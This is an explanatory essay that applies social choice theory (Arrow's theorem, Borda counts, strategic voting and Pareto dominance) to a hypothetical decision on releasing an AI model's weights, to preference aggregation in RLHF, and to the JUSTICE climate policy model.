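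The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise in 1967, arguing that society may care about giving people a fair chance. Suppose the developer tosses a coin between open release and holding back. The access group's expected score is 50 and the caution group's is 49.2. Someone who judges each choice by the group that does worse would prefer this coin toss to all four original options, since the best of them on that test, safeguarded release, gives the caution group 46.7. Harsanyi's society could never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, because its score for the toss lies halfway between its scores for the two. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the toss is no longer fair once the coin has landed. That reply is strong for a model release, since half the time the coin would commit everyone to an open release that nobody can undo.

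### Comparing gains with losses

A more basic difficulty is that a weighted sum requires an interpersonal comparison, which means judging whether one group's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Units matter too, since doubling all the access group's scores has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight. The sum does not require comparing how well off the groups are overall, since adding 50 to all of one group's scores raises every option's total equally.

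Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory in the 1950s, thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, so he limited his rules to rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Amartya Sen later showed that an impossibility result remains even with scores, unless people can also compare strengths of preference across individuals. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard such richer information as the most promising way to avoid this result.

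Rescaling each group's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1 violates Sen's condition α, because removing a losing option can change the winner. On the averages in the table, safeguarded release wins with 0.64, ahead of restricted release with 0.61. If a new law rules out open release, safeguarded release becomes the caution group's worst remaining option, so the difference between it and restricted release takes up more of that group's scale. Restricted release then wins with 0.57, against 0.50 for safeguarded release. Rescaling also assumes that each group has the same amount at stake, which the caution group, fearing a catastrophe, would deny.

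### What rankings can decide

A decision maker who distrusts all such comparisons could use only the groups' rankings. One such method, the Borda count, gives an option 3 points for each first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a fourth. In the worked example, every option gets a total of 3. Majority votes between pairs of options also tie, because the two groups' votes cancel out.

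More complex rules have the same problem. Suppose a rule treats the two groups alike and the four options alike, and it picks safeguarded release. Now suppose we swap the groups' ballots and reverse the names of the options, so that open release becomes holding back and safeguarded release becomes restricted release. The rule would now have to pick restricted release, even though the ballots are the same as before. Such a rule can at most reject the two options that somebody ranks last, and can't choose between the two in the middle.

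Kenneth May's 1952 theorem supports majority voting when there are only two options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, he proved that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never makes an option do worse when a vote changes in its favour, with one changed vote enough to break a tie. Majority rule still produces a tie when two opposed groups are the same size.

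Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that total utility is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. The access group has an average of 30 points at stake in the choice between safeguarded and restricted release, and the caution group has 20, so the access group would win. If misuse is certain to outpace defence, the stakes are 25 and 35, and the caution group would win. These weights break the tie, but setting them again requires comparing utility between people.

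Suppose the access group and the caution group each have 100 members and rank the outcomes in opposite ways, and one outsider joins them. The two groups cancel out in every pairwise vote and in the Borda count, so the outsider's ranking becomes the collective ranking for all 201 people. Each side would therefore have good reason to argue about who else gets a vote.

Theorists can break ties on a shared line of options by adding a "phantom" voter whose ballot somebody fixes in advance. Hervé Moulin used phantoms to build voting schemes that give nobody a reason to lie. But when there are only two real voters, one at each end of the line, the phantom is always in the middle and its favourite wins, so whoever fixes its ballot chooses the release option.

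### A voting cycle and Arrow's theorem

Real disputes have more than two sides, and additional groups can make voting harder. Leave restricted release aside and suppose three groups of equal size rank the other options:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access group | Open | Safeguarded | Holding back |
| Liability group | Safeguarded | Holding back | Open |
| All-or-none group | Holding back | Open | Safeguarded |

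The liability group fears lawsuits over a model that nobody can recall. The all-or-none group fears concentrated power, so it wants either everyone or no one to have the model. Its least preferred option is letting a company control access.

Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Two of the three groups prefer open release to safeguarded release, two prefer safeguarded release to holding back, and two prefer holding back to open release. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. A chair who puts the options to successive votes can get any result by choosing the order, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the first vote is between open and safeguarded release, open release wins and then loses to holding back. Starting with safeguarded release against holding back leads to open release, and starting with holding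 back against open release leads to safeguarded release.

Single-peaked preferences would prevent the cycle, but *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2014) points out that no arrangement of the options on a line makes all the rankings in this pattern single-peaked. When three options are on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. Here, each option is ranked last by one of the groups, so none can go in the middle.

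Arrow's theorem shows that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He listed five conditions for a rule that turns people's rankings into a collective ranking:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- *Ordering:* the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
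- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is nobody whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

If there are at least three options and two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second.

The theorem applies to rules that must handle any rankings people might have. It does not cause the deadlock between the access and caution groups. If their rankings could only ever be exact opposites, a rule would not need an unrestricted domain. A rule that always declared a complete tie would then satisfy the other four conditions, but it would be useless to a developer.

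Most practical voting rules give up independence. The Borda count is one of them, and in the original two-group example it lets whoever draws up the list break the tie. They could add a copy of safeguarded release with slightly clumsier filters, which both groups like a little less than the original. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points. Safeguarded release now wins with a total of 5 points, while the copy gets 3 and each of the others gets 4. Adding a clumsier copy of restricted release instead would have made restricted release win.

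If we give up independence, we can choose from many rules, but they disagree. Suppose the access group has 40 members, the liability group 35 and the all-or-none group 25. The majority cycle remains. The Borda count now selects safeguarded release, while an instant run-off, which drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, selects open release. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three respected rules each pick a different winner. A promise to "hold a vote" therefore settles little until someone chooses the rule, and a person who already knows the ballots can choose the rule that suits them.

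Another way out, which Arrow's framework excluded, is to have voters give each option a grade, such as "good" or "poor", and choose the option with the highest median grade. With an odd number of voters, this method meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. But it works only if people mean much the same thing by each grade. When their standards may differ widely, a theorem much like Arrow's applies. If the caution group calls an option "poor", the access group has to accept that this is as bad as its own "poor", which is also an interpersonal comparison.

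### Honest reports and individual rights

All these calculations assume that the groups tell the truth, which voting rules can't generally guarantee. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks a single winner without using chance, accepts every possible ranking and can produce at least three different winners, then either one voter is a dictator or somebody will sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* describes a wider result from 1973 that covers every deterministic procedure for collective decisions, including those that use scores.

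A weighted sum is easy to manipulate. With equal weights, the caution group can switch the choice from safeguarded to restricted release by reporting an average of 36 for safeguarded release instead of its true 46.7. The group gains 20 points from this lie. The access group can exaggerate in return. If each group gives 100 to its two favourite options and 0 to the others, all four options tie, and the scores no longer show strength of preference, which was their advantage over rankings.

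Some rules resist lying in special cases. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an AI's answer. Two give it 6 out of 10, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system averages the ratings, the third person can pull the result from 5 down to 4 by reporting 0. If it uses the median, the result is 6 either way. But this protection requires a middle rating. With two opposed groups, the usual median is the average of their two ratings, and each group can move it by exaggerating.

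Sen found a different conflict, between respecting unanimous preferences and respecting rights. Suppose a developer can run a trial of its model in one of two towns, or in neither. The cautious town most wants no trial, but would rather host one itself, where it can keep watch, than have the keen town host it. The keen town most wants the cautious town to host the trial and lose its fears, and it likes having no trial least. If each town has the final say between hosting the trial and having no trial, the cautious town chooses no trial and the keen town chooses to host. Yet both towns prefer a trial in the cautious town to one in the keen town, so the three outcomes form a cycle.

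Sen proved that collective preferences can form a cycle under any rule that accepts all possible rankings, respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. A weighted sum avoids the cycle because it gives nobody a final say, so it would override a town's right to refuse whenever people elsewhere gained enough in total. People who think of AI risk in terms of rights, such as a right not to be exposed to a danger they never accepted, will object to the sum for that reason, whatever weights it uses.

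### How AI companies already aggregate preferences

AI developers already combine conflicting preferences when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to predict these judgements by giving each answer a single score, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that this process implicitly chooses a rule for combining preferences, and that developers should choose the rule deliberately. They suggest, for example, asking several people to rank the same answers and combining their rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model.

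Researchers have since worked out the hidden rule, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

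Now suppose half the people giving feedback think like the access group and half like the caution group. Every comparison splits evenly, so every answer gets the same reward. Under the standard training formula, the chatbot then keeps whatever tendencies it had before the feedback. This again leaves the default in place, so whoever prepared the earlier version of the model has in effect made the decision.

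Some of the problems have technical solutions. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, and under a Borda-like rule the number of copies can affect the scores. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that a weighted version of the method corrects this by giving less weight to answers that have many near-copies. But somebody first has to define how similar two answers are, which can be contentious. Two replies about a political dispute might differ by one word that matters a lot to one side.

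Reward models can also fail in a way that ordinary elections don't. In practice, a reward model has to generalise to answers nobody has rated, so it can't give every answer a separate score. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a simple type of reward model can therefore rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. The model must fit all the comparisons with one set of parameters, and patterns that affect the overall fit more can outweigh a unanimous judgement. So a company could announce a sensible rule and still train a system that breaks it.

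Comparisons also fail to record how much people care. A population that is indifferent between two answers and one that is bitterly divided can both split 50–50. Paul Gölz and colleagues measured the possible damage as the ratio of average satisfaction under the best policy to average satisfaction under the policy the method learned. Their parameter η is larger when people more reliably pick the answer they prefer. When η is large, the worst-case ratio for the standard method is at least about η, and may grow as fast as η². The best ratio any method can guarantee from one comparison per person is about η/2. The worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably because wavering is a clue that they care little, whereas a perfectly reliable judge gives the same answer whether the preference is trivial or vital.

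Nash learning from human feedback achieves that best guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that does at least as well as any other mixture in pairwise comparisons, without relying on a single score, and it works even when preferences form a cycle. For the groups of 40, 35 and 25 members, that mixture is open release with probability 50%, holding back with 30% and safeguarded release with 20%. For a chatbot that answers the same question millions of times, a mixture can give each view a share of the answers. But a developer decides only once whether to publish a model's weights, so a lottery would still leave some groups with nothing.

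Asking people for more information helps too. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. A developer would then have to choose between maximizing total satisfaction and spreading it more equally.

The developer could also train several models for people with different values, or have one model present several views. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up and go to different restaurants. They warn that separate AI systems might come into conflict, and that a national government may need a single system for everybody. Splitting up won't work for open weights, because if the access group can download a model, the people the caution group fears can too.

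None of this research determines whose preferences should count. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether everyone affected should have a say, how to choose representatives, and whether experienced evaluators should count for more. The dispute over how much weight to give the access group raises the same questions, and a company that hires its own evaluators has already answered them.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that mathematics can settle such questions. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. A slight improvement to one of two equal options would settle the choice, but it may not when the options are on a par. A weighted sum can't represent this, because one extra point always breaks a tie. Dobbe and colleagues want people to deliberate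 about how to compare the options before anyone calculates, and they want developers to treat dissent as a sign that the specification needs to change.

Their criticism applies to anyone who treats a rule's output as settling the argument, but it also gives a reason to publish the rule. If the developer announced that it had weighted the two groups equally, the caution group would know that it had to get the access group's weight below 0.40 to replace safeguarded release with restricted release. It could then argue for that change, perhaps on the grounds that a catastrophe would harm many people outside both groups.

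## Does keeping objectives separate avoid the impossibility theorems?

Every voting rule and weighted sum runs into problems when it combines the groups' preferences, so one response is not to combine them. Joseph Kasprzyk, Patrick Reed and David Hadka recommend this for water planning in *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives*. They consider Arrow's theorem "of direct concern" to anyone who plans for several goals at once.

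Arrow's theorem about voting could matter to a water utility because each measure of a plan's performance can be treated as a voter. One measure ranks the plans by cost and another by reliability. A planner who merges the measures into one score, by weighting them or grouping similar ones, is in effect holding an election among them. Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka see the theorem as the reason a few measures can then dictate the design.

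They tested the idea on a city in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas that has to choose a mix of water supplies. *Many-objective de Novo water supply portfolio planning under deep uncertainty* (2012), an earlier study of a city in the same valley, used six objectives to evaluate plans that included a water market, both over ten years and in a single year of extreme drought. For the Arrow study, the researchers framed the problem in several ways, with increasing numbers of objectives and decisions. The versions that merged objectives into a few gave biased advice about risk, and separating the objectives reduced the bias.

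The study also found that adding objectives could make a computer search more effective, efficient and reliable when the search used Borg, an algorithm that adjusts its own methods as it runs. This removes a practical reason for merging objectives, since planners had generally assumed that adding them makes a search harder. The extra objectives still lengthen the list of options that a person has to read at the end.

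Advocates of using these methods for AI governance have repeated the argument about Arrow's theorem. The strongest version of the argument is that a search guided by a merged score discards options that score badly, so a decision maker who would have judged them differently never learns they existed.

That is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. A weighted sum uses exchange rates between the measures, which Arrow's framework leaves out, so the theorem doesn't show that a single measure must determine the result. The bias can arise more simply, from a difference in how widely each group's scores are spread. In the worked example, suppose a rival releases an equal model and an analyst gives the two groups equal weight. Safeguarded release gets a total of 125, open release 105, restricted release 100 and holding back 70. Holding back is the caution group's favourite, and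 it comes last partly because that group's scores in this future span only 45 points while the access group's span 80, so the analyst has unintentionally favoured the access group.

### A ranking with gaps

Dominance, the test behind the Pareto set, meets four of Arrow's five conditions. It works for any preferences people might have, respects unanimous preferences, compares two options without considering a third, and lets no group override another. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out because it fails the fifth condition, a complete ranking, by leaving two options unranked whenever the groups disagree about them.

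Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, worked out how much freedom this exception gives. He let the collective ranking leave some pairs of options unranked but still required it to be transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. He also kept Arrow's conditions on domain, unanimity and independence. Any rule that meets these requirements gives power to a group called an "oligarchy". If all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking places that option higher. If two members disagree about a pair, the pair is left unranked.

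The four release options show why. Suppose a rule ranks restricted release at least as high as safeguarded release, although the access group disagrees. Now add a version of safeguarded release with clumsier filters. Both groups like it slightly less than the original, so the rule must rank it below the original. By transitivity, the rule must also rank it below restricted release. Only the caution group wants that, so the caution group has overruled the access group on this pair. Independence means it would do so whatever either group thought of the other options. Weymark shows that a group with this power over one pair has it over every pair, which would make the caution group a dictator.

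By the same reasoning, ranking safeguarded release at least as high as restricted release would make the access group a dictator. Declaring a tie has the same problem, because it ranks each option at least as high as the other. A rule that treats the groups alike must therefore leave the two options unranked. Weymark proves that, with a slightly stronger unanimity condition, the dominance test MORDM uses is the only rule that treats everybody alike and meets all the requirements.

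This is a much better defence of keeping objectives separate than the claim about Texas. But it involves what Weymark describes as a trade-off between sharing power and completing the ranking. In the earlier example, the votes of the access, liability and all-or-none groups over three options formed a cycle. If one group holds all the power, the ranking covers all three pairs of options. If any two groups share power, it covers only the one pair they agree on, and if all three share it, it covers none.

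Incomplete rankings are not always a way out. *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (2008) extends Arrow's result to incomplete rankings under certain conditions.

### Somebody still has to choose

A developer has to pick one option, but a Pareto set can contain several. In the worked example, dominance ranks none of the six pairs, so it doesn't help the developer choose. If the developer settles the choice with a formula, that formula is an aggregation rule with the problems already described. If an executive or minister chooses by judgement, that person's view of whose losses matter more determines the outcome.

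That person is not necessarily a dictator in Arrow's sense, someone whose preferences prevail whatever everybody else wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can match the result in a single case by being on the winning side. A minister who sides with the caution group once may side with the access group next time.

The developer might then object that Arrow's theorem is irrelevant to its case. The theorem is about procedures that must work for any preferences, while the developer has one decision to make and already knows what the groups want. Economists in the tradition of Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson made a similar objection. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later theorems, proved in 1976, that apply to a single set of known preferences. They replace Arrow's independence condition with neutrality, which requires a rule to treat two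 pairs of options the same way if the pattern of preferences is the same for both.

Neutrality rules out choosing a compromise between the access and caution groups. The access group prefers the more open option in every pair, and the caution group prefers the less open one. For safeguarded release to come first, the caution group must win the comparison with open release and the access group the comparison with restricted release. A neutral rule can't decide the two comparisons in favor of different groups, because the pattern of preferences is the same in both. It can only put one of the extremes first or fail to choose.

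The best response is to reject neutrality, because under it the decision maker can consider only who prefers what. A developer may have good reasons to treat the two comparisons differently. The access group loses more by moving from safeguarded to restricted release than from open to safeguarded release, and open release is the only irreversible option. But those reasons are judgements about what matters, and the developer has to defend them.

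### Criteria as voters

In a 2005 paper that Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka cite, the philosopher Maarten Franssen argued that Arrow's theorem applies to engineering choices even when only one person is choosing. According to Gaertner's *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2018), the argument covers two situations. In one, a team of engineers disagrees about which design is best, which is a social choice problem. In the other, a single engineer ranks the designs by several criteria, such as weight, safety and cost, and wants an overall ranking. Franssen considers the two problems structurally identical because each requires a rule that combines several rankings into one.

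If Franssen is right, his argument supports half of the case for separating objectives. He explains why merging measures into a score resembles an election, but his reasoning applies equally to a person who ranks the options in a Pareto set.

Voters usually count equally, while engineers often care more about some criteria than others. Gaertner thinks the framework can handle this difference, for instance by counting an important criterion more than once. Another common answer is to fit a single utility function to the engineer's own preferences over whole designs, but this assumes the engineer already has the overall ranking that the criteria were supposed to supply.

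Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem has "only indirect application" to design. They observed that engineers nearly always want less of something, more of it, or an amount close to a target. Criteria like these tend to produce single-peaked rankings, which majority voting can combine without cycles.

Gaertner replies with a counterexample. Four designs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, have increasing power:

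| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
| Power relative to weight | *c* | *b* | *d* | *a* |
| Cost | *d* | *a* | *b* | *c* |

Two of the three criteria favour *a* over *b*, two favour *b* over *d*, and two favour *d* over *a*, so together they produce a cycle. The example is a little odd because the most powerful design is also the cheapest, but each criterion is of the simple kind that Scott and Antonsson describe.

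The philosopher Susan Hurley gave a different reply about moral criteria, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argued that a criterion, unlike a person who can change their mind, ranks a given set of options in only one way, so it makes little sense to demand a rule that works for every ranking the criterion might have given. This reply is reasonable for an engineer comparing designs by weight, although the theorems that use neutrality may still apply.

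Hurley's reply doesn't help with the release decision. The access and caution groups consist of people who can change their minds, so Arrow's theorem applies to them directly, whether or not Franssen is right about engineers. Franssen's argument matters within each group. Somebody had to decide how to combine the several concerns in the caution group's score, perhaps cyberattacks, accidents and concentrated power.

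### How each method escapes

Each method for picking among the options relaxes one of Arrow's conditions or uses information he excluded. The table shows seven methods applied to the original four options, with two groups of equal size. The weighted sum treats the three futures as equally likely. The regret rule counts the futures in which neither group's regret exceeds 35.

| Method | How it avoids Arrow's result | Outcome |
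|---|---|---|
| Pareto filter | Leaves the ranking incomplete | Keeps all four options |
| Equal-weight sum | Compares gains and losses between groups | Safeguarded release |
| Best worst score | Compares how well off the groups are | Restricted release |
| Fixed thresholds of 40 | Adds a standard of "good enough" for each group | Restricted release |
| Majority vote on one line | Restricts the preferences it accepts | Tie |
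| Borda count | Gives up independence | Tie |
| Regret of 35 or less | Gives up independence | Safeguarded release |

The methods that use only the groups' rankings don't produce a choice here. The others do, by adding information about how much the groups gain or lose, or about what the groups can accept, but their choices differ.

Engineers have still found some of the imperfect rules useful. Gaertner describes a proposal by Clive Dym and colleagues to rank designs with a chart of pairwise comparisons. The chart is equivalent to the Borda count, so it violates independence. Its proponents nevertheless report that it focuses designers' attention and often leads to good designs. Their report is more reassuring for colleagues who share a goal than for opponents who would exploit the rule's weakness.

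### How a losing option can change the result

Giving up independence can have a large effect. The table shows how many of the three futures each option passes under the regret rule, first with all four options and then with one of the extremes removed.

| Option | All four options | Without open release | Without holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | – | 0 |
| Safeguarded release | 2 | 2 | 3 |
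| Restricted release | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | – |

With all four options available, safeguarded release wins and restricted release passes in none of the three futures. Open release also passes in none, so an analyst might delete it to simplify the list. Restricted release then passes in all three futures and beats safeguarded release.

When open release is an option, it gives the access group its best result, and restricted release falls 45 points short of that in every future. Removing open release changes no scores, but safeguarded release now gives the best result, so the shortfall drops to 25, 30 or 35 points, depending on the future. The same reversal happens for any whole-number limit on the shortfall from 35 to 44.

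Arrow's independence condition compares situations in which people's preferences differ, so it isn't quite about deleting an option. Arrow illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after people have voted, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the example seems to miss the point, because nobody's preferences change when the candidate dies.

The regret rule also fails Arrow's actual condition. If all four options remain but the access group lowers its score for open release until it is no higher than its score for safeguarded release, restricted release passes in three futures and safeguarded release in two. Their order has reversed because one group changed its view of a third option, even though both groups' scores for safeguarded and restricted release stayed the same.

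A group can exploit this by proposing an extreme option. For example, the caution group could add the option of permanently deleting the model and score it 100 in every future. Safeguarded release would then fall 40 to 70 points short of the caution group's best result, so it would pass in no future. No other option would pass either, and the default would stand.

The order in which a team compares options can also change its conclusion. Suppose a team first compares safeguarded release, restricted release and holding back. Restricted release wins, so the team drops the other two and compares it with open release. Neither passes in any future, and the team concludes that nothing is acceptable. If it had compared all four options at once, it would have found that safeguarded release passes in two futures. Economists call a procedure path independent if dividing up the options in this way can't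 change the final choice. The Pareto filter has this property, which helps analysts who search in batches.

Engineers face a similar problem with the Pugh method, in which a team marks each design as better or worse than a reference design on every criterion. Collopy's *Pugh controlled convergence and social choice theory* examined all possible rankings for a range of problem sizes. In a typical application, the chosen design was wrong or depended on the arbitrary choice of reference in about a third of cases.

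Minimax regret can still be defended. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses failures of independence to identify ambiguity, where the chooser has no settled odds. On this view, a choice that changes with the list of options need not be a mistake, since it may show how uncertain the chooser is. That may be a fair account of one cautious person, but it gives an access group little reason to accept losing because someone edited the list.

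### What fixed thresholds assume

Fixed thresholds prevent this reversal, which is why Mogensen and Thorstad prefer thresholds to regret measures. Thresholds don't require anyone to convert one group's points into the other's, but they do require comparing the groups' minimums. The rule rejects a future if either group falls below its minimum, so it treats the two minimums as equally important. That is reasonable if both groups mean something similar by "good enough", but much less so if the caution group's minimum marks the edge of a catastrophe and the access group's marks an inconvenience. The same difficulty arises when voters grade options by different standards.

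Counting passes can also overlook a unanimous preference. If the copy of safeguarded release with clumsier filters scored one point lower throughout, both versions would pass in the same two futures at thresholds of 40. The rule would rank them equally, although everyone prefers the original. An analyst can fix this by removing dominated options first, but other ties will remain unless someone adds another rule. Each group can also still overstate its minimum, as the access group did when it claimed to need 50.

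### A later and more visible judgement

Keeping the objectives separate changes when someone makes the value judgement and how much they know when they make it. A minister who chooses from the Pareto set can see what each group would gain or lose from each choice. For example, choosing safeguarded over restricted release gives the access group 25 to 35 more points and the caution group 10 to 35 fewer, with the largest loss if misuse outpaces defence.

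The caution group can then ask the minister why those gains justify that loss, which it couldn't easily ask about a weight hidden in a computer model. It can also check whether the minister reasons the same way when the losses fall on the access group. But this works only if the minister gives reasons. A minister who studies the trade-offs in private and announces only a decision is no more accountable than an analyst with hidden weights, and may be less so, because another analyst can at least recover the weights from the model.

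## Do the groups disagree about values or about facts?

When a minister explains why safeguarded release is worth the extra risk, the caution group may object in two ways. It may think the minister has underestimated the chance of serious attacks, or it may accept the estimate but give such attacks more weight than the minister does. Evidence about attacks could settle the first objection, but the second needs a compromise or a rule about whose losses count. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues add that diagnosing the disagreement correctly lets decision makers identify who can help them resolve a deadlock.

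Analysts often don't separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. Helgeson notes that common definitions of deep uncertainty cover disagreement about both the value of outcomes and their probabilities. Some single numbers also combine values and facts, such as the discount rate, which economists who study climate policy use to express how much less a benefit counts for each year it lies in the future. At 1% a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $370,000 today. At 5%, it counts as about $7,600. The right rate depends partly on a fact, how fast the economy will grow, and partly on a value judgment, how much weight people should give to later generations.

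*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) puts both kinds of doubt into one set of possible discount rates and chooses a policy by minimax regret. The paper suggests that people who disagree might broadly accept such a rule, but acknowledges that using it this way is a radical departure when the dispute is about values. The rule produces a policy, but two economists who argue for rates of 1% and 5% still won't know whether to study growth or debate what they owe their descendants.

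### Swapping beliefs, then swapping values

An analyst can separate disagreement about values from disagreement about facts with two calculations. The first keeps a group's scores fixed and finds its favourite option under each group's expectations. The second keeps the group's expectations fixed and finds the favourite option under each group's scores.

In the worked example, each group's favourite option stays the same in every future. Swapping the groups' expectations about the future would change neither favourite, but swapping their scores would change both, so their dispute over the best option is entirely about values.

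Two teams of security specialists might both want fewer successful attacks and agree on all the scores, but still recommend different policies. Open release gets 80 if publishing the weights helps defenders more than attackers, and 10 if it helps attackers more. Restricted release gets 50 either way. One team puts the chance that defenders gain more at 80%, so it expects 66 from open release and recommends it. The other team puts the chance at 20%, expects 24, and recommends restricted release. If the teams swapped probabilities, each would reverse its advice, while swapping scores would change nothing because their scores are the same. Open release is better whenever the chance is above 4/7, or about 57%, so the teams would recommend the same option once evidence brought both their estimates to the same side of that figure, even if the estimates still differed.

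Whether the groups disagree about values or facts can depend on which two options they are comparing. The access group always prefers the package of safeguarded release with funded defences to restricted release, but the caution group does so only if a rival releases an equal model. The caution group would therefore favour the package if it put the probability of a rival's release above a threshold, which lies between 71% and 88% depending on how the remaining probability is split between the other two futures. The groups could thus agree on this pair after learning more about their competitors, even though they will never share a favourite option.

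The test can mislead when a score contains a hidden forecast. The caution group gives open release only 30 even when defence keeps pace. The group may have a settled dislike of any release that can't be undone, or it may expect attackers to find new uses for the model later. If the score reflects that expectation, the analyst should split the future into one where attackers find new uses and one where they don't, and ask the group to score each. Beliefs and values can also influence each other. For example, people who want to publish a model have a motive to believe that publishing it is safe.

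### JUSTICE: the same test on climate policy

Climate researchers have built a model for comparing the two sources of disagreement on a much larger scale. *Exploring the impact of modelling assumptions on distributive justice using JUSTICE*, by Biswas, Akoluk and colleagues, introduces the model, whose name stands for Justice Universality Spatial Temporal Integrated Climate Economy. It is an integrated assessment model, which links the economy to the climate so that analysts can weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

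JUSTICE divides the world into 57 regions, each of which produces goods and emissions and can pay to cut its emissions. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the economic parts come from an older model, RICE50+, while a fast climate model, FAIR, calculates the warming. A policy is a rule that adjusts each region's cuts as the temperature changes. Analysts test policies against 1,001 versions of the climate, all consistent with past warming, and five standard storylines about population and economic growth. The search for policies keeps four objectives separate: overall welfare, the number of years above a temperature limit, the welfare lost to climate damage, and the welfare lost to the cost of cutting emissions.

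The model represents values through the rule that combines the regions' welfare. Four rules are available:

- *Utilitarian:* add up welfare, whoever has it.
- *Prioritarian:* give extra weight to the worse-off regions.
- *Sufficientarian:* keep every region above a poverty line of $1.25 a day, then proceed as a utilitarian would.
- *Egalitarian:* give the worse-off extra weight and also penalise inequality between regions.

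A parameter φ controls the extra weight. If region *i* has a share qᵢ of the world's population and consumes cᵢ per person, the model calculates the equal level of consumption that would be just as good as the actual, unequal one:

E = (q₁c₁^(1−φ) + … + qₙcₙ^(1−φ))^(1/(1−φ))

When φ is 0, E is the plain average. When φ is 1, the formula doesn't work as written, and the model uses logarithms instead. Take two regions of equal population that consume 10 and 40. Their average is 25, but with φ at 1, E is 20. Taking 2 from the poorer region would lower E to 17.9, while taking 2 from the richer one would lower it to 19.5. A planner who gives priority to the worse-off will therefore charge rich regions a larger share of the bill.

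Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026), in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models*, compared the utilitarian and prioritarian rules by searching for a separate Pareto set under each. They then measured how much of the variation in emissions cuts came from each kind of uncertainty. Normative uncertainty explained over 50% of the variation in cuts for 2050. Uncertainty about population and the economy came second, and uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions mattered least. Deep uncertainty gains influence towards the end of the century, so this order does not last.

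The prioritarian rule produced policies with deeper cuts under all five storylines and assigned more of the cuts to developed regions, while the utilitarian rule spread the burden more evenly. Biswas and colleagues also found that the ethical rule mainly determined where the cuts fell. How deep the global cuts went depended mainly on which policy was picked from the Pareto set, a choice that MORDM leaves to the decision maker.

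The 50% figure reflects the study's choice of inputs as well as the climate dispute. Suppose ethics and economic growth independently contribute variances of 6 and 4 to the cuts, so that ethics explains 60% of the total. If the analysts had considered growth paths twice as spread out, growth's variance would rise to 16 and the share for ethics would fall to 27%, even with the same ethical views. The comparison of rules may also mix two ethical questions. JUSTICE discounts future welfare under the utilitarian and sufficientarian rules, so some of the prioritarian rule's urgency may come from its treatment of later generations rather than its concern for poor regions.

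In an earlier presentation of the project, *Normatively Robust Mitigation Policy to Equitably Distribute the Remaining Carbon Budget*, Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2025) made the bolder claim that policies which hold up under rival ethical views "can bridge the gap among policymakers with diverse perspectives". The search can find policies that score well under both the utilitarian and the prioritarian rule. But even among policies with similarly high scores, those from the utilitarian search charged developing countries more, while those from the prioritarian search charged developed countries more. Negotiators from India and the United States would notice that difference, and the study did not involve any negotiators.

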